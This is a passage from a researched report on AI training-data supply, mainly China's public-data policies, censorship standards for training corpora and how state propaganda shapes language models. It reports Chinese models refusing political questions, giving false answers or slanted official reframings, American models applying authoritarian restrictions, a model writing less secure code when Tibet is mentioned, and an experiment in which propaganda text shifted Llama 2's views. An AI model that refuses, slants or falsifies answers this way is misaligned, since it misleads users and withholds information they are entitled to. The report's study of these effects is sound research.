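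Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to study how companies' use of data changed after the GDPR took effect. Two years later, European companies were storing 26 percent less data than comparable American companies and doing 15 percent less computing. The researchers estimated that the law raised the cost of data by about 20 percent on average. This is probably the best evidence that privacy law makes data-intensive work more expensive. The companies did not necessarily lose useful training data, however, because the GDPR is meant to make them delete records they no longer need.

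Neither study measures how well AI models perform. A company that stores less data can still train a good model if it keeps the data that matter for training. Any comparison of finished models would also leave out startups that never found an investor.

### Effects on model quality

To measure the effect on quality, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the European data and compare the results, for instance on regional slang or local customs. No public study has done this for Meta's posts. The Cologne judges thought Meta probably needed the posts to adapt its AI to different regions, but they were judging the evidence in an urgent case and did not measure how much the model would improve.

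Meta's earlier work suggests that a strong general model does not need user posts. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and said it had not trained the model on its users' data. Llama 3 was among the best models of its time whose parameters anyone could download. Llama 4, released a year later, was trained on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, though Meta had not yet begun training on its European users' posts. Many developers found Llama 4 disappointing. The posts were not necessarily to blame, because Meta had also changed the model's design and much of its other training data, but they were not enough to make it a success.

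## China's national programme to supply data for AI

Chinese leaders have concluded that the state supplies too little data to AI developers. Government departments, public hospitals and utilities hold enormous amounts of data, but much of it never leaves the office that collected it. Since 2022 the central government has tried to release more through new rights in data, a new agency, licensed operating companies and, since October 2026, a national data company. Most of this effort would be unnecessary if Chinese developers already had easy access to government records.

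### Why departments withhold data

In its September 2022 guide to a national government data system, the State Council's General Office listed faults in the existing arrangements, including weak coordination, a poor match between supply and demand, inconsistent standards and inadequate security. The Ministry of Justice later described departments as unwilling, afraid or unable to share data, according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*, an article on a 2025 regulation.

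A department that shares its data has to prepare them, while another office benefits. The department may also lose influence once it is no longer the only one holding the data. Officials have reason to fear sharing because a leak can lead to disciplinary action, while withholding data rarely does. In 2021, Karpa and colleagues described the same incentives among local officials.

Even departments willing to share data run into technical problems. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) explains that they built their systems at different times and to different standards, so their formats often don't match. If one office files companies by tax number and another by name, someone has to match the entries before a developer can train a model on the combined records. Departments also collect the same information twice, and some of their data is incomplete, wrong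 or out of date.

In *政府數據共享活動的結構性治理*, the legal scholar Chen Jinbo (2025) writes that departments may overuse shared data if nobody controls access, a "tragedy of the commons", but that the data go unused if too many departments can each refuse access. Developers mostly face the second problem. Many businesses do not know what public data exist or whom to ask, according to *government data sharing administrative regulations*, a briefing on the 2025 regulation.

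### Data as a factor of production

In 2019 the Communist Party's leaders listed data as a factor of production, the economists' term for inputs such as land, labour and capital. In December 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council built a policy on this idea in a document often called the "20 articles on data". Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, explains that the document separated three rights: to hold data, to process and use them, and to operate products made from them. This lets organisations trade access without first settling who owns the data. For example, a power company could keep its meter readings while a developer trained a model on them and a third company sold the resulting forecasts.

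Under the 2022 policy, raw public data should stay where they are, and users should receive models, verification services and similar products rather than copies of government files, so that the data are "usable but not visible". A developer would work much as it would in the secure environments of the European Health Data Space, and it would be just as unclear whether it could take its trained model away.

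In 2023 the central government created the National Data Administration to lead this policy. It belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, rather than to the police or the internet regulator. By May 2024 all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland had set up their own data bodies.

Local governments had already tried to create markets for data. Guizhou, a province in the south-west, opened the first data exchange in 2015, and one of the exchange's managers predicted trading of 10 billion yuan. By 2019 the exchange was handling about 5 million yuan a year. Shanghai's exchange handled 1.16 billion yuan of transactions in 2023, but Stokols considers the amount of data on the exchanges paltry. Private companies fear that listing their data could attract regulators' attention or reveal trade secrets, and they can sell data to one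 another under an ordinary contract.

A professor of digital governance in Beijing told Stokols that treating data as a tradeable asset may make it harder to use for other purposes. For example, a hospital that used to withhold records out of caution might now do so in the hope of a better price.

### Licensed operation of public data

Under licensed operation, also called authorised operation, a government chooses a company to prepare public data and sell products based on them. The term "public data" is broad here. Shanghai's 2021 data regulation covers data that state bodies and public institutions collect in their work, and data from suppliers of water, electricity, gas and public transport. None of these data have to be open to the public.

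Shanghai set up a municipal data company in 2022 and made it the licensed operator of data from the city government and city-owned enterprises. By mid-2025 at least 27 provinces and autonomous regions had a similar company, according to Stokols. The general manager of the one in Qingdao compares its work to preparing land for others to build on.

National rules on licensed operation have applied since March 2025. A licence normally lasts no more than five years. Operators provide products for public administration and public welfare for free but may charge for commercial uses within limits that the authorities set.

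This system could spread the benefits of public data more widely than a police camera contract, because many developers can buy from the same operator and no longer have to persuade each department separately. However, if the operator charges too much, prepares the data badly or favours a related company, developers may have nowhere else to get the same records.

There are many figures on the use of public data, but they are weak evidence of its use in AI training. Fujian province has connected more than 2,000 government information systems to a shared platform. According to Guangming Daily, the platform offers over 40,000 data catalogues and 6,500 interfaces, and users have made nearly 150 million downloads. A catalogue lists what an office holds, and a download may be a single small table. The figures also do not show how many users were AI developers.

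### The 2025 regulation on sharing between departments

Premier Li Qiang signed the Regulations on Government Data Sharing in 2025, and they took effect on 1 August that year. They are the first national administrative regulation devoted to the subject. They define sharing as one government department using another's data, or giving it data, to carry out official duties. An AI company therefore cannot use the regulations to request records.

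Government departments must list their data in a common catalogue and classify the data by how far others may use it. They may not set extra conditions for sharing, and they need a legal reason to refuse a request. Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025) reports that departments may not collect information from the public again if they can get it from another office. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) adds that each department must have a team responsible for sharing.

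The regulation also addresses officials' fear of blame. According to a summary by 新华社 (2025), China's state news agency, whoever manages the data at each stage and whoever uses them are responsible for their security. A department that receives records must look after them, so the official who supplied them should be less likely to be blamed if they leak later. Higher-level departments must also return data to the local offices that need them. Local officials have often had to supply data to national databases that they could not fully use.

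This kind of sharing mainly makes public services faster. Chuzhou, a city in the eastern province of Anhui, has pooled 26 billion records from 60 public bodies and supplied records to its offices 41.6 billion times, according to the newspaper China City News (2025). One applicant there said the permits for a haulage business used to take half a month and now take a day.

Developers could still benefit indirectly, because licensed operators can find and combine records more easily if departments have already catalogued them, corrected them and put them into common formats. Operators would need separate permission to use the data, because the sharing regulation does not authorise commercial use.

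### High-quality datasets

The National Data Administration also wants more "high-quality datasets", its term for data that has already been collected and processed, that developers can use directly to train a model, and that improves the model's performance. In August 2025 it reported that China had more than 35,000 such datasets, totalling over 400 petabytes (400 million gigabytes). Size is a poor guide to their value, since an hour of video takes up far more space than a shelf of medical textbooks. The total also does not show how much of the data came from government records.

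In June 2026 the Administration published a draft plan to have tested datasets in place by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) lists the sectors the plan covers, including science, manufacturing, farming, energy, finance, healthcare and education. The plan also covers self-driving cars, robots, and drones and other low-altitude aircraft. Policing is not on the list. The Administration wants the datasets to combine text, code, images, sound and video.

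A power company on the Wujiang River in Guizhou used such data to forecast output up to 15 days ahead. It combined weather, water, power station and grid data, and trained models on several years of local records. In the company's own tests, the forecasts were about 92 percent accurate for wind power and 95 percent for solar. Xinhua's *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that accuracy improved by about 4 percentage points in a year. Better data probably contributed, but the company also built new models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data.

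Some developers are creating data that no government office holds. Xinhua describes a 21-year-old in Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, who tidies a flat and washes dishes while wearing a camera headset. His recordings help train robots to grasp objects and move around obstacles. A company in any country could hire people to do this without access to police cameras or government files.

The official figures for the whole data industry are a misleading measure of how much data China supplies. The industry's output was 6.78 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in 2025, and it had 482,000 companies at the end of the year, according to China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026). But almost three-quarters of that output came from data software and from products linked to "token services", which sell the use of AI models by the amount of text processed, so the industry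 can grow quickly without any government department releasing more records.

### China National Data Group

On 20 October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang inaugurated China National Data Group, a company directly controlled by the central government and headquartered in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Its task is to develop and use data resources, support AI and connect the country's data infrastructure, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

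The Group has registered capital of 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion. 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元* gives the owners' shares from the company register:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| State Council's asset regulator | 20% |
| China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom | 15% each |
| State Grid and China Southern Power Grid | 12.5% each |
| China Xiong'an Group | 10% |

The owners have committed these amounts but may not have paid them in full yet. The chairman, Jian Qin, previously ran China Unicom, and the general manager, Chen Ronghui, was a deputy head of the National Data Administration. Stokols describes the Administration as setting policy and the Group as carrying it out in the market. He sees the Group as an attempt to consolidate the scattered exchanges and provincial data companies.

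The Group's owners hold some of the most detailed data in China. Phone companies have records of where their customers go, and grid companies have records of when homes and factories use electricity. Buying shares in the Group does not transfer these records to it. A phone company would generally still need its customers' separate consent under the PIPL to supply their location data. Grid companies could more easily supply data on generation and equipment, because most of it describes machines rather than people.

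The Group plans to try out licensed operation and the pooling of public data in Xiong'an, according to China National Radio (2026). The city's computing centre already holds more than 40 billion data records, and the city has over a million sensors. The report describes a business based on preparing data and providing AI services. Cheng Xiaoli, who runs a private data storage company in Xiong'an, hopes to work with the Group on medical data.

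The terms for AI developers are not yet publicly known, including which ministries will supply data, what the Group will charge, and whether private developers will get the same access as state-owned ones. It is also unclear whether the Group will handle police data, or how it will share work and revenue with the provincial companies. Tao and Ma (2026) report in *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* that Song Ding, a researcher at the China Development Institute, expects the Group to break down data silos, but it has existed for too short a time to show whether it will. The government does not expect the main framework of its national data infrastructure to be in place until 2029.

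### The draft opinions of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on the use of data for AI. They have 12 points, and the full Chinese text covers both training and inference, the stage at which a finished model produces output. For companies, the main rules on training are:

| Origin of the data | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| The company's own operations | It may train on data it collected lawfully |
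| Smart devices or cloud services that a business customer uses | The customer may copy the data and train on them; the provider needs the customer's explicit authorisation |
| Derived data | The company may train on them or supply them to others if its processing substantially changed the original data and greatly increased their value |
| A purchase or licence | The buyer may train on the data unless the contract rules it out |
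| Work on behalf of a client | The contractor has no rights in the data by default and needs the client's explicit authorisation to train |

The last point of the draft requires anyone using these permissions to comply strictly with the PIPL and the Data Security Law, and to protect privacy, trade secrets and copyright. A company that collected customers' addresses to deliver parcels therefore still needs a legal basis under the PIPL to train a model on them.

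The draft rule on purchased data would settle a common uncertainty about whether a buyer can train AI on the data when the contract does not mention AI. If a manufacturer sold five years of machine readings to a software company under such a contract, the company could train on the readings or supply them to another developer for training. A seller that objected would have to put a restriction in the contract. The rule would help developers most with older contracts, which the parties signed before they had thought about training.

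The draft also encourages data sellers to register their rights to the data they sell. The buyer could later use the registration certificate as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and authorities would explore treating the certificate as an important factor in reducing or waiving the buyer's civil or administrative liability. This could make companies more willing to buy data whose history they cannot check. But if the registry mostly accepts the seller's word about where the data came from, a certificate could make unlawfully collected data look safe.

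Under the Chinese draft's most generous provision, a company may still have rights in a model it has already trained, even if the training data is later found not to comply with the law. The company must bear its legal responsibility, and keeping the rights must not itself break the law. This protects a developer from losing an expensive model because of one bad dataset, but it also weakens the deterrent, since a company may decide that a better model is worth a fine. Unlike EU law, the draft contains no power to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, though it leaves room for other laws to provide one.

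Under the draft's rule on contractors, they would have no default rights in the "raw", "process" or "result" data of their work. The draft does not define "result data", but if the term included a trained model's parameters, a company could no longer assume that it owned a facial recognition model it had trained on police footage. A police department could still give the company explicit permission, as long as the camera regulations and the PIPL allowed it.

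Other points encourage AI companies to pay for data or offer their models in exchange, and to give creators free AI tools. Companies must also prevent unlawful output, which in China includes banned political content. Companies that take reasonable precautions could face less liability if a model produces such output anyway.

The draft permits companies to use data they have obtained, but it does not oblige any public body to supply data. It only calls for public data to be more standardised. Even in final form, the opinions would be policy guidance, and a court would still have to apply the PIPL, copyright law and the contract. The ten-day consultation was due to close on 6 December 2026. On 2 December, a report on the news site Sina described the text as a draft open for comment, and no final version had appeared.

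### Growth as the aim, security as a condition

Officials give different reasons for this programme than for the police camera networks, which they justified partly by the need to prevent protests. At the inauguration of the Group, Ding talked about opportunities in AI and new competitive advantages for the country. The November draft is meant to expand the supply of data and develop "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology.

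Security mostly appears as a limit on these aims. Ding told the Group to balance development and security. When the State Council approved the sharing regulation in May 2025, it called for breaking down barriers between departments while keeping data secure. China's network data regulations, which apply to companies as well as public bodies, require stricter protection for data whose leak or misuse would do more harm to the country or to individuals. Cautious officials can therefore cite security as a legitimate reason to keep refusing to share data.

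The older motive, surveillance, remains. At the same May meeting, the State Council also wanted shared data to improve "social governance", a term that can include policing and the prevention of unrest. China Brief warns that a fully integrated system would be a powerful tool of control. But much of the recent policy is hard to explain by surveillance alone.

### A hospital's records under the Chinese rules

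Suppose a public hospital group in a large Chinese city wants to help a developer build a model that detects lung cancer. The hospital group has ten years of chest scans, along with doctors' notes and the patients' later diagnoses.

Under a definition like Shanghai's, the records are public data. The 2025 sharing regulation does little for the hospital because the developer is not a government department. If the city has included hospital data in its licensing scheme, the hospital could supply the records through the city's data company. The company could prepare the scans and let the developer train a model on them in a controlled environment, without copying them.

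Even if the operator is licensed, the hospital would generally need separate consent from each patient to give the developer identifiable records for its own use. The hospital would struggle to get this consent for records from ten years ago, since some patients have moved and others have died.

The hospital could instead anonymise the records, because the PIPL does not apply to information that nobody can trace back to a person. Pseudonymisation would not be enough. Scans may be suitable once the hospital removes names, dates and other identifying details. Doctors' notes are much harder to anonymise, because they may mention a patient's job, family or rare illness. The developer might have to train on scans and diagnoses alone, which could be enough to detect tumours.

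The hospital could instead hire the developer to build the model on its behalf. The hospital would remain responsible for the records and would need a legal basis for using them to train the model, while the developer would face the same PIPL limits as a police contractor. Under the November draft, the developer would also need explicit authorisation to train its own models on the records. The contract should therefore specify who owns the finished model and whether the developer may sell it to other hospitals.

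The hospital could register anonymised scans before selling them. Suppose someone later discovers patients' names in a corner of several hundred images. The registration certificate might reduce the developer's liability, and under the draft the developer might keep its rights in the model. The hospital could still face an investigation, so its managers carry much of the risk while the developer gets most of the commercial benefit. The managers might reasonably decide not to take part, and the draft would not compel them to. Under the European Health Data Space, by contrast, hospitals will have to supply data once an access body has granted a permit.

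A city could supply bus timetables, water pressure readings or hourly traffic counts much more easily. These data identify nobody, so the city would mainly have to check for security risks, put the files into a common format and agree on a price. The data could considerably improve a traffic or maintenance model but would add very little to a general language model. Police video of the same streets would still fall under the camera regulations, and a licence to operate public data would not by itself allow the city's data company to sell the video for product development.

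## Chinese content rules and their effect on training data

China's National Data Administration wants AI developers to have more data, but the country's internet regulator limits what they may train on. Its rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) extend the censorship of Chinese websites to language models. The rules ban content that undermines social stability, and they make developers discard data. Officials also cite social stability as a goal of police cameras, which may give some developers extra data.

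### The 2023 measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the older censorship system, in which companies must remove banned content themselves and the regulator can fine or close those that don't.

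Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 7 requires developers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and try to make their data more accurate, objective and diverse. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

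The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company could train a model for research or for foreign customers without following them, but it would have to follow them to sell the same model at home.

The regulator's officials made companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for testing and examined the training data as well as the models' answers, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. In a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for copying web pages.

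### Screening a corpus

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC), sets out the detailed requirements. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support the registration and testing of AI services, so a developer that ignores it may be unable to launch. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

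Training data can fail for any of 29 reasons. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include pornography and terrorism as well as subversion and damage to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 12 concern matters such as copyright, trade secrets and privacy. The standard calls all such content "illegal and unhealthy". A developer screens its corpus, the body of text it collects to train a language model, as follows:

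1. Before collecting anything from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it may not collect from that source.
2. After collection it checks another sample. If the share exceeds 5 percent, it may not train on any of the data from that source.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, software or human checks.

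An appendix explains how to assess the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass.

Suppose a developer wants to use a discussion forum with 1 million posts. The developer checks 2,000 of them and finds 120 that break the rules, or 6 percent. It has to leave out the whole forum, including about 940,000 posts that are probably harmless. If it had found only 80 violations, or 4 percent, it could have collected everything and then tried to filter out the roughly 40,000 posts that break the rules.

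Suppose the finished corpus contains 10 million texts. No more than 160 texts may fail in a manual check of 4,000, and no more than 20,000 in a software check of 1 million. A corpus that barely passes both checks could still contain a few hundred thousand unacceptable texts. The standard therefore allows a fair number of bad texts from approved sources, but when a source is rejected, developers have to discard its good texts too.

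The standard sets no minimum sample size for checking a source. If the developer checked only 100 posts from the forum with 6 percent bad content, it would find five or fewer bad ones about 44 percent of the time, and the forum would pass. A developer that wants to use a source therefore has an incentive to keep the sample small.

The standard allows foreign text but requires developers to combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, without specifying a ratio. Developers may not copy web pages whose owners have forbidden automated collection.

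The privacy rules are strict on paper. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items for personal information, and the developer needs consent or another legal ground for any that is found. But the PIPL's rule on lawfully public information may provide that ground for much of the data taken from the web.

### Test questions for the finished model

The standard also regulates the model's output. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, of which 29 also apply to training data and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The assessor samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

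Two more question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the other contains at least 500 that it must answer, including questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The assessor draws at least 300 from each. If the assessor draws 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything about politics.

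Developers can meet these targets through fine-tuning, which is training on selected examples after the main training on a large corpus. A model may therefore have learned about a banned subject and still refuse to discuss it. A person must approve each fine-tuning example meant to make the model's answers safer.

It is uncertain how closely companies follow these rules. CSET (2025) doubts that developers rushing to release new models will fully heed the standards. The rules on outputs are probably easier to enforce than those on training data, because an official can test a chatbot in an afternoon but cannot read the billions of web pages used to train it.

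### Corpora of official values

The authorities also supply text they want models to learn from. One officially approved corpus contains 50 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Developers can download it from the internet regulator's website after registering, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 300 times as many, so the approved corpus could make up only a small part of a modern training set. It could have more influence if developers used it for fine-tuning.

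A research institute under the regulator built a chatbot on Xi Jinping's political thought. The Decoder reported that the chatbot draws on a curated collection of texts and that the institute was still testing it internally. Limiting the chatbot to these texts makes its answers more predictable but gives it much less information to use.

In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) present more than 250,000 rules based on China's 12 official core values, partly because they consider existing tests biased towards Western values. Developers can use the rules to test or fine-tune models. The rules can change a model's moral judgements but contain little of the knowledge that developers lose when they reject whole websites.

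### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship also changes what people write. Karpa and colleagues compared it to a tax on information. The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied how it affects the censors' own software. A model built to detect dissent has to be trained on examples of it, but people who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves or hide them in puns and coded phrases, so the training data contains few examples. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

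To test the idea, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, writes that Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect political sensitivity. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. This is probably because people in a crisis write things they had previously avoided, which are missing from the model's training data.

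Yang then tried adding training data. More posts from the censored network barely helped, because they had the same gaps, but Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter made the model significantly more accurate. Free discussion abroad can therefore make censorship in China more accurate. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and the political scientist Margaret Roberts describe how censored and propagandistic text also influences AI built in democracies.

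The finding concerns only the censorship of posts, and it applies best to things people choose to say. Residents can decide not to post a complaint, but they can hardly avoid every camera on the way to work. The police could therefore have excellent data on faces even where repression has left them with poor data on opinions.

### Ways around the problem

The Hong Kong activist Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that, in academic simulations, foreign data did not fully make up for the bias in domestic data. He also points out that people on Weibo use slang and wordplay that rarely appear on Western platforms. Law's account is compatible with Yang's result, since a model can improve a lot and still miss much of what Chinese users mean.

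Large language models may be a better remedy. They learn from text from all over the world, including accounts of events that Chinese websites omit, so a censor may need far fewer local examples to adapt one. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of about 133,000 examples of content for a language model to check for sensitive subjects. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, which shows that people still write about these subjects. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian research institute ASPI, also finds that the Chinese authorities are using language models to automate censorship.

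It is unclear whether these models make censorship cheaper overall. In a conversation published by Truex, Jennifer Pan notes that they also produce far more text for censors to sort through. According to Law, software does the first check and people still decide the ambiguous cases. Farrell notes that governments can also learn about discontent through petitions and opinion polls whose results only officials see.

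Censors can respond once they know what to look for, so they do not need a model that predicts everything. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion spread on Chinese networks before censors suppressed it, and one user reported that a private joke about immortality had disappeared from WeChat. The authoritarian data problem is most serious in the hours before censors recognise a new phrase or symbol, such as the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022.

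### False alarms and missed threats

A model that looks for dangerous people usually gives each person a score, and even with better training data, someone has to decide how high a score justifies action. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags many innocent people (false positives), while a high one misses many real opponents (false negatives).

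Because real opponents are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The middle row below uses Anastasopoulos and Lian's example of a model that is 99 percent accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat to the regime. The other rows use invented error rates to show what happens when officials move the threshold in a city of 1 million people.

| Threshold | Threats found | Threats missed (false negatives) | Innocent people flagged (false positives) |
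|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 49,995 |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

At the middle threshold, only about one in 100 flagged people is a real threat. The police can investigate all of them, which is expensive and creates resentment, or ignore most of the alerts.

Unlike Yang's problem, which concerns what a model can learn, the calibration dilemma concerns how officials use its scores. Adding uncensored data may reduce both kinds of error, but officials must still choose a threshold as long as the model makes mistakes.

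Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in claiming that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A model that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people in the same city, along with nearly all the real threats. That accuracy is hard to reach when opponents are rare and change their behaviour to avoid detection. Some governments also do not care much about false positives, and the authorities in Xinjiang have accepted them on a large scale.

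### State media in training data

Propaganda adds text to a corpus, and censorship removes it. In 2021 Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia subject to censorship, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They trained word embeddings on each. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. "Democracy" was closer to words such as "chaos" in the Baidu embeddings and to words such as "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings. The difference carried over to software that used the embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative.

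*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia as common sources for language software. According to Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and the Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. A developer that collects every entry from both will therefore get mostly Baidu Baike's censored text.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for state propaganda in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. It compared the collection's Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had selected for an official study app. Of the 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from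 the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest were copies on other sites, so blocking official sites would not remove most of this material. Chinese developers also have little reason to remove it. Their screening rules exclude sites that criticise the state but keep official news, which should increase its share of the remaining data.

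Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by training Meta's Llama 2 further on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and ordinary web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. The model's answers described China as an autocracy before the training and as a democracy after 64,000 scripted articles.

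The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary training corpus. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers caution that models are more sensitive to documents added late in training. Llama 2 had also been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment.

American chatbots show a similar pattern, however. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, they found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose each language about equally often. The researchers later tested GPT-5.5 on 38 countries and found that its answers were more favourable to those in power in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The Chinese state can therefore influence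 an American model without regulating the company that makes it or giving that company any data.

The problem can be worse for smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data. Developers training a model in Uyghur have few other texts to choose from, so the model's answers to the people most exposed to surveillance in Xinjiang may follow the official version of events most closely.

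### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered subjects such as protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent.

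Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

These failures come partly from gaps in the Chinese text that the models learned from, but those gaps are unlikely to be the main cause. Deliberate restrictions on what models may say fit the evidence better. If the gaps were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also behaved more like the American ones on less sensitive political questions.

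ChatGLM, which refused least often, was the only Chinese model in the study that predates the 2023 measures. That suggests the rules had an effect, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Counting refusals may become a less useful test of censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how Chinese models that analyse images have begun to give the official interpretation instead of refusing to answer. This is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because they may take a slanted answer for a neutral one. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models also sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere.

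### Effects beyond politics

Chinese developers have built very capable models despite the content rules. Pan and Xu note that DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models when it came out in January 2025, even though DeepSeek refused more than a third of their political questions. Text about mathematics, programming or chemistry rarely contains banned opinions, so screening probably removes little of it. Screening probably removes more text about history, law, journalism and social science, and more of the informal language found in forums that fail the 5 percent test.

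To measure the loss from screening, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one on the original corpus and one on the screened version, and compare them on ordinary tasks. No developer has published such a comparison. DeepSeek's success shows that a censored model can be excellent, but it does not show whether the model would have been better without the rules.

Political restrictions can affect practical advice on subjects such as public health. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when asked about past failures of the Chinese government, DeepSeek steered the conversation towards the health system's achievements. This may not matter for routine care such as treating a broken arm, but a model that repeats official positions could mislead doctors in an outbreak like that of early 2020, when Chinese authorities played down the new coronavirus and stopped health workers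 from contradicting them.

Political training may also affect the code a model writes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary tests. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 percent, although the location was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike suspected an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Party's positions but did not establish the cause.

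## The training data of Chinese language models

Three of China's best-known families of language models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Their developers say they trained them on web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text written by other models. They don't mention police footage or government files, but they disclose too little for outsiders to rule out some state data. Stronger evidence against a large state contribution is that a general language model could learn little from such material.

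### What the developers disclose

DeepSeek gives the most detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as for the company's V3 model. Mathematics and code remain core components. DeepSeek added more languages and prioritized long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports. It also added "agentic data", which help a model use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

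In separate documentation, DeepSeek (2026) says its main training data consists of public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. A small part of the question-and-answer data for later training may come from users' input, which DeepSeek says it anonymises. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the technical report names no datasets or licence sources. DeepSeek's suppliers could therefore include one of the companies licensed to sell Chinese public data, although nothing published suggests this.

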